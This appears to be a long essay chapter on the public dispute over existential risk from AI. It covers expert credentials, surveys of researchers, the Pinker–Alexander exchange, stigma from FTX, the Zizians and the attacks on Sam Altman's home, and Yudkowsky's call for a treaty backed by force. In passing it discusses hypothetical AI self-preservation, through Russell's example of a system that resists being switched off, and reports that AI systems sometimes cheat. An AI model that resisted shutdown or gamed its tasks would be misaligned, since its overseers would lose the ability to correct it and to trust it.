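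Pinker treated several disciplines as relevant expertise. He complained that discussions of the AI threat were "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and other sources of knowledge, and that the people involved pile one dubious assumption on another. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced the passage with approval.

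People who fear AI also question their opponents' expertise. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, argues that AI researchers usually know one branch of their field well and aren't experts on AI safety just because they work on AI, much as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to the famous AI researchers his own side often cites as authorities on extinction.

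### Outsiders with their own vocabulary

The early arguments about superintelligence came mostly from outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree. His institute and LessWrong published much of the work as reports and forum posts, and readers criticised it in the comments. This kind of review was fast and could be rigorous, but professors who wanted a quick sign of quality had no journal name to go by. Nick Bostrom's position at Oxford helped the arguments' credibility, though some computer scientists held it against him that he was a philosopher.

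The community also coined terms that few outsiders knew, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. A shared vocabulary saves time for people who have read the same things, but newcomers can't easily tell whether a term refers to an established result or somebody's hunch.

Critics complain that they can't find an official version of the AI doom argument to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say they want to engage with people who think their company, Mechanize, will help destroy the world, but that "there is no standard argument to respond to". Their essay also appeared on the EA Forum, where a reader replied that in the Sequences, a series of several hundred essays on reasoning, Yudkowsky had anticipated their insistence on empirical evidence. The reader may have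 been right, but a critic who gets this reply still has to search the essays for an answer.

A few donors, especially Open Philanthropy, funded much of this work. Researchers who depend on one donor and read one another's posts are likely to pick up the same assumptions, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent researchers.

The community's standing improved when academics with conventional careers took up the subject. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began warning about superintelligence in the mid-2010s. In 2016 a group that included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described possible failures in terms any machine-learning researcher would recognise. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. Geoffrey Hinton and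 Yoshua Bengio spoke out in 2023, and a year later they published a warning in *Science* with 23 co-authors, including Daniel Kahneman.

Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. The third winner, Yann LeCun, thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. Others with long careers in AI agree with him, including Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford. Kaplan told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI was "a made-up risk" and about as worrying as aliens landing tomorrow. He doesn't appear to underrate the technology, since he has argued that something like AGI may already exist. Readers who try to settle the question by credentials will find good ones on both sides.

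Politicians tend to mention only one side's credentials. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes two members of Congress in November 2026, neither of whom mentions LeCun in the quoted remarks. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's estimate and spoke of "some of the world's leading scientists", and Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists had to warn Congress before it acted.

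A survey of many researchers is more informative than the opinion of one famous researcher. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. This is strong evidence that the worry has spread well beyond LessWrong, but weaker evidence about the size of the danger, because the respondents are experts on present systems and may have been more worried than those who didn't respond.

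### A test of what AI experts know

Many experts worry about existential risk from AI, but others dismiss it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested one explanation, that the sceptics don't know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn connections, and AI-safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he was working.

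Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." The table gives the share who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Field | All respondents | Academics |
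| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | machine learning | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | machine learning | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | machine learning | 43% | 26% |
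| Markov random fields | machine learning | 41% | 44% |

Scalable oversight refers to ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the third step of the core doom argument. But in his results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and others had at least come across the term.

People who knew less about these concepts tended to worry less. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had at most about 25 people, so the 15% is about four people.

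Field takes his comparison of AI safety with cybersecurity from Yampolskiy. He concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. This is plausible, because someone who has only seen *The Terminator* will reject a claim about malicious robots that no serious researcher makes.

The association could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Similarly, most people who can explain succussion, the vigorous shaking of a homeopathic remedy, probably believe in homeopathy, but that doesn't show that learning the term would convert doctors.

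Field's sample makes this second reading hard to rule out. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who learn these terms on the job and mostly chose it because they were worried. Their reported average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so there seem to have been seven of them. They disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. By a rough calculation, they alone could produce most of the correlation if they also knew instrumental convergence well.

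Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding an idea. Machine-learning engineers routinely use empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on its training data, yet 43% of Field's experts had at most heard of the phrase. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence".

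Part of the survey comes closer to testing cause and effect. Field randomly gave each person one of four short passages and asked for their opinions again afterwards. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. This counts a little against the idea that ignorance causes scepticism, since sceptics who merely lacked information should have become more concerned when they got some. But people learn little from under five minutes of reading, and only 87 got that far in the survey. A proper test would give a course on AI safety to a random half of a group of sceptics and compare the two halves some months later.

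A dispute about evidence can easily become a dispute about who counts as a scientist. One sceptical respondent objected to a passage that extended a trend into the future, writing, "Anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." But the experts as a group were less divided than this answer suggests. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

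### Disagreements among people who know the arguments

Ignorance can't explain disputes between people who have argued about AI in public for years. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, examines what such people say in interviews several hours long. The interviews come from the podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist whose guests include both LeCun and Yampolskiy.

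Several language models broke each guest's opinions into chains of premises and sorted the premises into five kinds: definitions, present facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. The models also filled in premises that a speaker seemed to rely on without stating. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% had such premises. Two people checked the chains for a sample of thirty speakers.

The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, and asked the models whether one person could consistently hold both. The answer was no for 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% for AI and jobs and 26% for AI and human relationships, so optimists and pessimists contradict each other far more often about existential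 risk.

The models were used to trace each contradiction to its root, a disagreement that would remain if the others were resolved. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what present systems can do. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from mistakes. LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and defences to keep pace, so that a personal AI assistant would block a manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, because it would require software with no bugs for a century or more, and one failure could be final. Most of the disagreement in the wider debate about existential risk was also about forecasts and causes.

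This helps explain why experts don't settle the matter. Machine-learning researchers most clearly know more than the rest of us about present facts, and the two sides rarely disagree about those. Koçak and colleagues also mention an earlier project that brought experts from opposite sides together for months, after which their views were hardly any closer.

Their method is limited because one podcaster chose the guests, and people don't always state the reasons that persuade them. A language model also inferred the unstated premises, which may not match what the speaker meant. The researchers claim only to describe the arguments, not to judge which are sound.

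### How the news makes an expert

Most people meet these experts on television or in a newspaper, after a journalist has selected them. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity, and he quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how the news constructs expertise. For example, a producer who needs a guest by the evening might choose someone who worked at a famous AI company because they sound qualified. That appearance could then lead other producers to invite the same person, while a sociologist who studies how AI affects hospital patients may never get a first invitation.

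After leaving Anthropic, Jacob Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against people who had called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so Marcus thought he could presumably testify to what people there believe. Some of his other claims were outside his expertise, and Marcus complained that the media rarely distinguish between the two kinds of claim.

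The distinction applies to Marcus too. He told readers flatly that they didn't need to worry about extinction by 2030. He has studied the weaknesses of neural networks for decades, which gives him good reasons to doubt fast progress, but his reassurance is also a forecast about systems nobody has built.

Josh Marshall, founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, makes the broadest complaint about insiders' competence. In *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he says that most of them know very little about the fields from which they expect catastrophe to come. He also wonders where their probabilities come from, and compares the discussion to a late-night dorm-room conversation, with one person putting the risk under 10%, another over 10% and a bold one over 50%. He links this style to venture capital, where investors fund ten groups of twenty-somethings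 with extravagant plans because one might succeed.

Marshall is right that an AI researcher who predicts a man-made plague should ask a virologist how hard it would be to make one. People who fear superintelligence answer that they don't need to name the weapon, just as a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. But this reply depends on the AI outmatching us as thoroughly as the grandmaster outmatches the beginner, in a world where it may need laboratories and months of experiments to get anything done. Virologists and engineers know a good deal about those obstacles, so their judgement matters even if no one can predict the AI's plan.

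Marshall doesn't conclude that people should ignore the warnings. He noticed left-leaning critics reflexively dismissing Coxon as another attempt to scare the public, and thought this fit their assumptions too easily. He was willing to believe what the insiders had seen for themselves, that AI systems often do things their makers didn't intend and sometimes cheat.

### Pinker and Alexander

The most prominent argument about AI doom in 2026 was between Pinker, a psychologist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, neither of whom builds AI. On 20 September, Alexander told Pinker on X that Pinker had done enough calling people like Alexander "paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to a public debate.

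Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He said such debates reward zingers and depend on who happens to be in the audience. Instead, he set out four arguments that go back to his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

Pinker's first objection is that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. Alexander answered with evidence from Pinker's own field. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and Alexander cites studies that found something similar in rats and primates. For AI, he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a range of tests. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper that claimed to prove no machine could ever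 be larger than a human, since a snake is longer than a person but not as tall. "Bigger" is vague in such cases, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

This deals well with the claim that "more intelligent" is meaningless, but not fully with Pinker's further point that any system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. An AI could be far better than people at every test and still have to wait weeks for cells to grow in a dish. How much that would slow it down is an empirical question that can't be settled by correlations between test scores.

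Pinker's second argument is that doomers confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Evolution gave humans both, but engineers could build one without the other. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a desire to dominate. Russell often gives the example of a system told to fetch coffee, which may resist being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Pinker's argument works against films about vengeful robots, but to answer Russell he would have to show that useful systems won't pursue goals in this way.

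He also objects to the scenario in which a machine turns everyone into paperclips, because a system clever enough to conquer the world should be clever enough to understand what people meant by their instructions. This argument is more persuasive than it was in 2018, since language models usually interpret vague requests correctly. Doomers reply that a system can understand a wish without caring about it, just as a con man understands that his victim wants to keep the money.

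Pinker's last argument is that engineers would hardly give a system control over the world without testing it first. But IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the news coverage, reports that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and failing to foresee how recklessly companies would release their products. The second admission does more to weaken his argument, which depends on engineers being careful. Pinker does take bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and recommends independent oversight, accountability and human control, much of which Alexander would presumably welcome.

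Pinker and Alexander admired each other, and theirs could have been an ordinary disagreement. In a 2021 post, Pinker called a typical Alexander essay "deeper, better reasoned, better referenced" and ranked it above 99% of opinion pieces in the mainstream media. Alexander had dismissed people who said they had lost respect for Pinker over AI in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019). He wrote that respect was irrelevant because Pinker was a "black box" that produced ideas for readers to evaluate.

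By 2026 the dispute had turned to respect. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people feared AI only because they were male, that their unconventional lives made them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names, apologised for any inadvertent offence, and stood by his view that most doom scenarios were preposterous. He said that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking a person. Both accounts may be accurate, because Alexander's charge covers what Pinker shared as well as what he wrote.

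Alexander objected mostly to boundary-work. Once people have dismissed someone as ridiculous, he can't win them back with better arguments, because they have stopped listening. That may be why Alexander wanted a debate even though he agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth. He called Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and said, half-jokingly, that he had proposed a debate because California law forbids duels. He would have liked to read Pinker's words aloud on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after every sentence.

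Pinker replied again on 23 November, in an essay that takes about 52 minutes to read. Its first part, titled "Really? Really?", opens with the extinction passage from AI 2027, which Alexander helped write.

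## Stigma by association with people and events

Critics also judge people who fear extinction by their associations. An engineer who says that AI worries her may face criticism over a cryptocurrency trader she has never met, because the trader gave money to people who say the same thing.

### Courtesy stigma

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman described how discredit spreads from a person to those around him, such as the loyal spouse of a mental patient or the daughter of an ex-convict. He called this a "courtesy stigma" and thought it weakened as it spread, so the daughter's friends might feel a little of it too. The risk of sharing a person's stigma gives others a reason to avoid or end a relationship with him.

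In a 2003 experiment by Michelle Hebl and Laura Mannix, people rated a male job applicant less favourably after seeing him beside an overweight woman, however slight their relationship seemed.

Goffman wrote about people, but discredit can also spread from a person to his group and then to the group's beliefs. After a crime, reporters look for the forum the suspect used, and readers remember the forum's best-known belief. Anyone who holds that belief may then have to answer questions about the crime, even if they have never visited the forum.

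### What a scandal can be evidence of

The people a movement associates with are sometimes good evidence of how far to trust it. If its leaders trusted a swindler after several people had warned them about him, outsiders have a reason to trust those leaders less on matters that outsiders can't check. The reason is stronger if the leaders' teaching encouraged him, and weaker if they had already thrown him out.

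The size of the group matters too. Americans commit roughly five homicides a year for every 100,000 people, so an average group of 10,000 Americans would commit about five in ten years. A well-educated group should commit fewer, but one killer is still weak evidence about the other 9,999 people.

A scandal can give people reason to trust a community's testimony about AI less, but it doesn't make the core claim any stronger or weaker.

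### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to build it. The threat supposedly worked on anyone who had heard of it, so reading the post would put readers in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. He later said he hadn't believed the argument, but was angry that somebody would publish an idea he thought could harm its readers. The ban made the idea famous, and in 2014 *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

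The argument has an obvious flaw, because once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for what they failed to do years earlier. Roko addressed this with unconventional theories of rational choice, popular on LessWrong, in which an agent may carry out a threat because its victims could have predicted that it would.

The basilisk came from within AI-risk circles. A member posted it on LessWrong, the community's main site, and the reaction of the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, drew attention to it. A few readers were distressed, but hardly anyone was persuaded. Critics still cite the basilisk as proof that the community is a cult. It is fair evidence that clever people on LessWrong could follow a strange argument a long way, and that Yudkowsky moderated poorly that week. It is not evidence against the core claim about AI risk, because someone who believed in the basilisk would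 go and work for an AI company, and the core claim implies the opposite.

### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He was one of the best-known effective altruists. When Bankman-Fried was a student, William MacAskill had encouraged him to earn a fortune and give it away. MacAskill later advised the FTX Future Fund, which listed AI among its main interests. The fund's staff resigned as the exchange collapsed.

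Commentators quickly connected the fraud to AI. That same month, Timnit Gebru argued in *WIRED* that effective altruism, backed by people like Bankman-Fried, was promoting a dangerous brand of AI safety.

Of these cases, FTX reflects worst on the movement's judgement. In 2023 *TIME* reported that several people had warned the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried years before FTX collapsed. The leaders have some excuse, because professional investors with far more reason to inspect the accounts also missed the fraud.

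Bankman-Fried's ideas may have mattered as well. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, and would keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), but the chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 800. This is a good example for anyone who worries that effective altruists trust expected-value calculations too much. But it's an odd one to use against people who fear extinction, since their usual complaint is that AI companies are making this sort of bet with everyone's lives.

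### The Zizians

Investigators have linked six deaths between 2022 and 2025 to a small group that the press calls the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety. The dead were a California landlord, one member's parents, a US border agent and two members of the group. The group combined militant veganism with LessWrong's ideas about rational choice and a theory that the two halves of the brain can have separate personalities.

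LaSota and others had attended rationalist events but turned against the community. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a masked protest outside a rationalist gathering. People in the community warned one another about the group for years before the killings became national news. None of the killings was obviously connected to AI. The landlord was due to testify about an earlier attack on him, and the agent died in a shootout at a traffic stop.

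The case has nevertheless become part of the argument about doom. Steven Balik, an investor who debated Shapira in April 2026, brought up the Zizians while criticising Yudkowsky's rhetoric. Ozy Brennan, who defended effective altruists against the TESCREAL charge, made a better criticism from inside the community, asking in 2025 why rationalists had produced several cult-like groups. Part of Brennan's answer is that LessWrong's founding essays seem to promise an art of thinking that will make readers part of a small elite shaping humanity's future. When that doesn't happen, some readers look for a leader who says he can make it happen. This is a reason to worry about how high stakes affect lonely and ambitious people, and it would apply even if the stakes were real.

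### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, he was hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. He told guards that he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside", according to the criminal complaint described in KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Police found kerosene and a document about "our impending extinction", which included the names and addresses of AI executives. According to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, he had written that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to lead by example.

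The man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and said that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI (Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026)). In July she said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). If she is right, talk of extinction may have influenced the content of his psychosis without causing it. Prosecutors call the attack planned and targeted, which doesn't rule out psychosis.

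Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car near the same house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun, and The Advocate mentions no connection with AI. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* nevertheless treated both incidents as the work of the movement's followers.

Moreno-Gama had only a weak link to organised campaigners. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, called him a "PauseAI member" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI systems, denies this. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In December he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned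 (The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026)). He also asked on the forum of a separate group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned there. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

Sam Kirchner gave critics a stronger example than Moreno-Gama because he co-founded Stop AI, which made it hard to treat him as an outsider. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing when Goldman wrote in April. The groups he had belonged to did enforce their rules. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025, and Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, had earlier expelled him and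 his co-founder from her group because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

### The argument that doom claims lead to violence

After the April attacks, several writers argued that the people who warn of extinction were partly responsible. The Dossier comes closest to giving the whole argument:

1. If AI is likely to kill everyone, almost any act that might prevent it is justified.
2. Prominent people tell the public that AI is likely to kill everyone.
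3. They are therefore telling the public that violence is justified, and they share the blame when somebody commits it.

The Dossier accepts that the campaigners seem sincere in their condemnations, but says they have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". It asks what they would do if democracy proved too slow.

The first premise follows from the size of the danger only if the ends justify any means. The Dossier attributes that view to effective altruists by saying that most of them are utilitarians. But MacAskill, the movement's best-known philosopher, writes that calculations seeming to justify harming people for a greater good are almost never right in practice. Yudkowsky similarly argued in 2008 that people evolved to find noble reasons for grabbing power, so anyone who finds himself reasoning towards murder should distrust the reasoning.

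The premise fails even for a strict utilitarian if violence doesn't lower the risk of extinction. If an attack lowers the chance of extinction by $d$, and extinction would destroy something of value $V$, the benefit of the attack is $d \times V$. If the attack turns the public against a ban and so makes extinction more likely, $d$ is negative, and a larger $V$ makes the attack worse.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) gives reasons to think $d$ is not positive. If one executive changed his mind, his company would replace him. If one company closed, its rivals would buy its chips. A ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in Texas. Closing 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, and would only delay extinction slightly. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however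 desperate the parent is.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay complained that the puppies don't represent the reasoning of someone who believes that killing Altman would help. This is the argument's weak point, because Yudkowsky concedes that an attack might buy a little time, and someone who overrated that time could draw the wrong conclusion. History suggests that the political damage would outweigh any time gained. A 2006 study by the political scientist Max Abrahms found that 28 terrorist groups had achieved 7% of their policy aims. The April attack fits the pattern, since its main political effect so far has been to put peaceful campaigners on the defensive.

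When advocates say that violence won't work, some critics take them to be hinting that it would be fine if it did. Zvi replies in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that advocates talk about effectiveness because people might not know that violence is ineffective, while almost everyone already agrees that it's immoral.

Other causes have also been associated with the violence of a few supporters. Many Americans believe that abortion kills hundreds of thousands of children a year. Very few of them have attacked a clinic, but those few have killed eleven people since 1993. In 2010 a man who had said that Al Gore's climate film helped to awaken him took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in Maryland to demand programmes about saving the planet. It would be strange to hold Gore responsible, and stranger still to lower an estimate of sea-level rise because of what the man did.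 People who feared nuclear war in the 1940s and 1950s worked for treaties. As Yudkowsky points out, they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity.

The argument about blame is more plausible in a weaker form. Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" without explicitly calling for violence. This is probably true of some people. So many people have read doom narratives that the proportion who turn violent must be tiny, but it can still include somebody with a petrol bomb.

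That risk, like the distress that warnings may cause, is a reason to word them carefully, not to hide an honest estimate. Care matters most when a warning concerns named people. The blogger Andy Masley, whom Zvi cites, urged caution about describing individuals and made the comparison with abortion. An anti-abortion extremist shot the doctor George Tiller in 2009, after a television host had repeatedly called Tiller a baby killer.

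Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment and, at the margins, extremism. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives frightened people an alternative to violence. There is little direct evidence for either claim, or for Weiss-Blatt's.

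### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

People who make the violence argument usually cite an essay Yudkowsky published in TIME in March 2023. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the biggest clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

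He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He wanted allied nuclear powers to be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Shapira remembers Marc Andreessen seizing on the word "airstrike" as proof that the whole movement was violent. Vice based its headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, on the nuclear passage in Yudkowsky's essay. The essay accepts a risk of nuclear war but doesn't propose starting one. It does treat advanced AI as the worse danger, so the headline is harsh but has a basis in the text. Yudkowsky added within two days that he had never suggested a nuclear first strike. He meant that countries should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation.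 He also says that some opponents have made up quotations in which he calls for bombing or nuking data centres.

His main defence is that a law differs from an outburst of violence because people can learn the rule and avoid the punishment. Every law, including tax law, ultimately depends on force, and most people can tell tax collection from robbery. On this reading, the essay does not support a man with a Molotov cocktail, who acts alone, breaks the law and leaves every other data centre running.

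The defence is weaker against a point that a reader made on the EA Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that the strikes could hit countries that had never signed the agreement. That goes well beyond enforcing a treaty. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be extraordinary and cited Israel's 1981 destruction of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned that attack as a violation of the UN Charter. So he proposes that governments use force openly and after fair warning, but it isn't clear that the force would be lawful. People can reasonably find that alarming even though he didn't tell individuals to attack anybody.

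### Keeping a distance

Goffman's prediction that people end discrediting relationships seems to describe what happened to the rationalists' funding in 2024. That June, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop funding several "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of those in any one field. It said it was overstretched, since each new cause took up its leaders' time and they felt less committed to some than to others. It also said the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

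The announcement didn't list the causes. But in *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024), writing for its partner Open Philanthropy, named one subject that Good Ventures would not fund, whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Readers added wild animals and invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong, said in the comments on Berger's post that he could no longer get grants either, although his organisation works on AI safety. He described the policy as a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions.

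Moskovitz spent hours answering. At first he agreed with a comment that mentioned his public reputation, and said that research on digital minds encouraged people to imagine *Terminator* scenarios when they heard about AI safety. He then withdrew his agreement because he thought readers had misunderstood it, and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He objected that everyone else had framed the debate around reputation, while he cared about his own responsibility. He no longer wanted to wake up to "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform". He blamed rationalists for making room for such people through their habit of "decoupling", judging an idea apart from who holds it and what else it might imply.

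Reputation was still part of it, since he also wrote that he couldn't divorce himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". But a donor who dislikes what his money pays for has a moral reason to stop even if nobody finds out, and the term "courtesy stigma" describes that reason poorly.

Moskovitz said that AI safety deserved more of his attention, so he was not backing away from extinction warnings. Good Ventures also planned to keep increasing its giving overall. When another reader pointed out that most of the bad press had been about FTX and AI risk rather than the causes he was dropping, Moskovitz answered that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations. Habryka expected the opposite result because he thought that giving way to reputational threats invites more of them. He has since argued on a podcast (*Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*)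 that a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation before Open Philanthropy could fund it. The podcast's own host called the episode one-sided. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and a few other areas.

Leaders of AI companies have distanced themselves from the name "effective altruism". Sam Altman has called the movement "incredibly flawed", and two of the board members who voted to fire him in 2023 had ties to it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has also kept her distance, despite her company's closer ties to the movement. She told *WIRED* in March 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology, and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Yet her husband co-founded Open Philanthropy, and her brother Dario was an early signatory of the movement's giving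 pledge. Her remark may have been literally true, since many people share the movement's concerns and dislike the label, but it would have misled a reader who knew nothing else about Anthropic. The company still held the belief eighteen months later, when it was warning investors about existential risk.

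## What it costs to speak, and to stay silent

People who expect others to judge them by their associations have a reason to keep quiet about the risk of extinction from AI, and the more they could lose, the stronger that reason is. A junior academic can lose the respect of the people who decide on her career, while a senator mostly risks a week of bad press. Some people have also gained a great deal by speaking about the risk.

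| What is at stake | Losses | Gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic standing | Colleagues treat the subject as science fiction | Yoshua Bengio chairs an international scientific report on AI safety |
| Jobs and pay | Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose his OpenAI shares | Companies and institutes now pay people to work on the danger |
| Funding | Oliver Habryka says he can no longer get grants from Good Ventures | Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have supported others for years |
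| Political access | Opponents accuse advocates of helping China | Vice-President Vance read AI 2027 |
| A hearing for one's other views | Critics cite the extinction claim to dismiss everything else | A bestselling book, and podcasts with a loyal audience |

People who lose a job after speaking out can also end up better off. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said this was partly because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security, but OpenAI denied it. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting superintelligence within the decade, and by 2025 he was running an investment fund of more than $1.5 billion. His essays also urged America to stay ahead of China, which probably made them more appealing to officials and investors than a plain extinction warning would have been.

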